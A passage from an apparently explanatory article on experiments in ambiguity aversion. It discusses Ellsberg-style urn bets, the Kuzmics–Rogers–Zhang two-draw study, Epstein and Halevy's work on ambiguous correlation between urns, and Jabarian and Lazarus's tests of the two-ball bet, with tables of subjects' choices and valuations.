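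Between 27 and 52 per cent of subjects, depending on the treatment, violated this prediction. But the test relies on a separate measure of each subject's attitude to risk, and someone who disliked risk and picked an urn at random would violate the prediction half the time. The bet on matching colours doesn't need this measure, because everyone should prefer a higher chance of the same prize.

### Two draws before the bet

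Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, showed people two draws from the unknown urn before they bet on a third. As in their coin-toss experiment, one urn had 49 white balls out of 100 and the other had an unknown mix of green and yellow. A subject could bet 10 dollars of prize money on white from the known urn, or on green or yellow from the unknown one. Before seeing the two draws, she wrote down a bet for each of the four possible results, and the actual draws determined which bet counted.

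Someone who always bets on white wins 49 per cent of the time. She would do better to bet on whichever colour is drawn first. She then wins if the final ball matches the first, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is now the share of green balls. This probability is at least one half for every mix, so the plan always gives her a better chance of winning than betting on white.

The 27 subjects, all students at Washington University in St. Louis, mostly did something else.

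| Bet after two greens | After green, then yellow | After yellow, then green | After two yellows | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | White | White | Yellow | 13 |
| Green | Green | Green | Yellow | 5 |
| White | White | White | White | 3 |
| Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | 2 |
| Four other plans | | | | 4 |

Under the most popular plan, the subject bets on the colour drawn if the two draws match and on white, from the known urn, if they differ. She could do better when they differ. Green followed by yellow is exactly as likely as yellow followed by green, whatever the mix, so the order works like a fair coin. If she bets on green after one order and on yellow after the other, she wins half of these cases on average, compared with 49 per cent if she bets on white.

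Kuzmics and colleagues prove that any plan that picks white after two or more of the four results is worse than some other plan if the unknown urn holds both colours. If the urn holds only one colour, the plan may be equally good. They count such plans as Ellsberg choices, and 18 of the 27 subjects chose one. The other nine chose plans that an expected-utility maximiser could choose.

With so few subjects, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from 46 to 83 per cent. Someone answering at random would choose such a plan 41 per cent of the time, because 33 of the 81 possible plans have white at least twice. But chance can't explain why 13 people chose the same plan. The sample is large enough to show that this behaviour isn't rare, but too small to support the researchers' claim that it is about as common as in ordinary Ellsberg experiments.

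The mistake also costs little. Subjects with the most popular plan lose one percentage point when the two draws differ, which happens at most half the time, so they lose at most 5 cents on average.

Kuzmics and colleagues argue that people make these choices and Ellsberg's for the same reason, and that models of ambiguity aversion therefore probably explain neither. After subjects had made their choices, the researchers asked what they would have chosen without the two draws. Of the 17 who had picked white after both mixed results, 15 said white, compared with 2 of the 9 whose plans fitted expected utility. No money depended on this answer, and some subjects may just have wanted to be consistent.

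The motive could still be ambiguity aversion. A subject who considers only the case in which the draws were green and yellow faces almost exactly Ellsberg's original choice, in which maxmin allows her to bet on white. Her only mistake is that she doesn't combine the two mixed cases, like someone who considers Raiffa's coin before the ball.

### Not knowing how two urns are related

When two balls come from different unknown urns, a person may also worry about how the two mixes are related. Epstein and Halevy (2017), in *Ambiguous Correlation*, studied this with two urns that each held two balls, red or black in an unknown mix. Students at the University of British Columbia could bet on whether two balls, one drawn from each urn, would have the same colour or different colours. They could also bet on the colour of the ball from just one urn.

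Suppose a student prefers betting on red to betting on "same", and black to "different". As with Ellsberg's own bets, no single set of probabilities fits these preferences, because the probabilities of red and black must add up to 1, and so must those of "same" and "different".

The relation between the urns could explain her choices. "Different" is a poor bet if both urns have mostly the same colour, and "same" is a poor bet if their majority colours differ. The one-urn bets don't depend on this relation. The pattern shows that not knowing how the urns are related bothers her more than not knowing the mix in one urn. It doesn't measure how much she dislikes ambiguity in general, because the one-urn bets are also ambiguous.

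To show a strict preference in the choice experiments, a student had to take a bet that paid one dollar less than the alternative.

| Experiment | Students | Preferred the one-urn bets | Preferred the two-urn bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 and 2014, choices | 111 | 37% | 9% |
| 2015, choices | 129 | 19% | 8% |
| 2015, price lists | 74 | 34% | 24% |

The remaining students' answers were consistent with a single probability for each event. So some students do show an aversion to an unknown relation, but far from all, and this aversion is largely separate from ordinary ambiguity aversion. Of the 60 students in the 2015 choice experiment who strictly preferred the known urn in Ellsberg's original bets, 12 preferred the one-urn bets here and 8 preferred the two-urn bets.

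Students who prefer both the known urn and the one-urn bets can't be treating the two unknown urns as identical. If the urns had the same mix, a bet on "same" would win at least half the time, so it would be at least as good as a known bet and better than red from an unknown urn. Epstein and Halevy represent these choices with a three-stage model in which a person has separate attitudes to the relation between the urns, the mix and the draw. They suggest that investors may have a similar worry, and may see little benefit in spreading their money across shares if they don't know how the returns are related.

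### Do people think both balls come from the same mix?

This worry could also rescue the models from the two-ball bet. Suppose a maxmin person treats two draws from the unknown urn as though they came from two separately filled urns, each with a chance of red anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Her worst case is then a chance of 0.3 for one ball and 0.7 for the other. The balls match with probability

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42,

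so she prefers the known urn. She has misread the bet but hasn't broken monotonicity.

Jabarian and Lazarus had 192 people also value a bet on two balls from two unknown urns filled separately. On average, people valued it 1.7 cents less than the two-ball bet on a single unknown urn, and the difference wasn't significant. They accept that they can't rule out this misreading, but argue that it wouldn't be enough to explain the result, because two urns filled by the same random procedure produce matching balls at least half the time on average. The claim about matching is true, but a person who doesn't know the procedure may still fear that one urn is mostly red and the other mostly black.

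Epstein and Halevy's 2014 experiment suggests that students do notice whether the balls come from one unknown urn or two. When both balls came from a single unknown urn, 8 of 37 students strictly preferred a one-ball bet on that urn to "same". When the balls came from two unknown urns, 34 of 75 strictly preferred the one-ball bet. The groups were small, but the difference is significant. These students were playing for about 50 dollars, so they may have read the instructions more carefully than people who could win 3 dollars online.

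Jabarian and Lazarus propose a better test, which is to tell people that at least 95 of the 100 balls are the same colour without saying which. Someone who understands that both draws come from this urn should expect to win more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with only about half the time for someone who imagines two separately filled urns.

People might instead suspect that somebody changes the mix after the first draw to prevent a match. If so, they should value a bet less when the known urn comes first and the unknown urn second than when the order is reversed. The experiment found no significant difference between the two orders, so this suspicion probably doesn't explain why people avoid the unknown urn.

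### Do they understand the bet?

Jabarian and Lazarus gave 179 people some information about the unknown urn to find out whether they knew that an uneven urn is better. These are the average values of the two-ball bet.

| Red balls in the urn | Chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 99 cents |
| 60 to 100 | at least 0.52 | 132 cents |
| 95 to 100 | at least 0.905 | 208 cents |
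| No information | at least 0.50 | 97 cents |

Of the 179 people, 147 ranked the first three urns correctly. The group was no less averse to the unknown urn than everyone else, although half of its members had valued these three bets first. The researchers conclude that misunderstanding isn't the main reason people avoid the unknown urn.

The last row of the table makes this doubtful. People valued the completely unknown urn no more than the urn with 40 to 60 red balls, even though it could have been far more uneven. They seem to have recognised the advantage of an uneven urn only when someone told them about it. A strong dislike of the extra ambiguity could also have cancelled out the advantage, but other answers suggest that people had trouble with the calculation. In another group, 158 people valued a two-ball bet on an urn for which they knew every mix was equally likely. This bet was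 a compound lottery with an overall winning chance of 0.67, yet they valued it about as little as the bet on the unknown urn.

Nobody explained to these subjects why uneven urns are better. When Kuzmics and colleagues explained the argument in the coin-toss experiment, many more subjects acted on it. Jabarian and Lazarus suspect that its videos partly revealed what the experimenters wanted. A video about the two-ball bet could have the same flaw, but researchers could at least use it to test whether people still pay more for the known urn once they know the formula.

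### The source or the complexity?

People may also dislike any bet that involves the unknown urn, regardless of how it affects their chances of winning. Jabarian and Lazarus tested this with bets that used one ball from each urn. The ball from the known urn serves the same purpose as Raiffa's coin, because it is equally likely to be either colour. The two balls therefore have a chance of exactly one half of matching, whatever the mix in the unknown urn and whichever urn is drawn from first.

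People valued both of these bets significantly less than two draws from the known urn, and about the same as two draws from the unknown urn. Someone who reasons one ball at a time should not mind the unknown urn coming first, since she knows her chance of winning after either colour is drawn. A dislike of the unknown urn itself fits these answers better than ball-by-ball reasoning does.

The source models can describe this dislike only if people don't expect the unknown urn to be very uneven. If a person thinks a coin toss decided the colour of each of the 100 balls, she gives two balls from the urn a 0.505 chance of matching, and even a slight dislike of the source would make her choose the known urn. If she thinks every mix is equally likely, the chance is 0.67. In the experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues with eight-ball urns, the median weights suggest that a 0.67 chance from the unknown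 urn gets a weight of about 0.6, while an even chance from the known urn gets 0.50. A typical person in that experiment would therefore choose the unknown urn.

It is harder to tell whether people dislike the unknown urn itself or the complexity of the bet. Adding a second draw to the bet on the known urn lowered the average value people placed on it by 8.5 cents, although the chance of winning stayed at one half. Switching from the known to the unknown urn then lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. People who strongly disliked the two-ball bet on the unknown urn also tended to dislike the two-ball bet on the known urn and compound lotteries, with correlations of about 0.95 after correction for measurement error. Jabarian and Lazarus measured each dislike against the value of the same one-ball bet. This raises the correlations, but probably not to 0.95 by itself.

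Epstein and Halevy measured the effect of complexity by repeating their bets with two known urns, each holding one red and one black ball. Every bet then had a one-half chance of winning, yet 20 of 43 students strictly preferred some bets to others. With unknown urns, 50 of 78 did. Complexity can therefore account for many of these strict preferences, but they were significantly more common with unknown urns.
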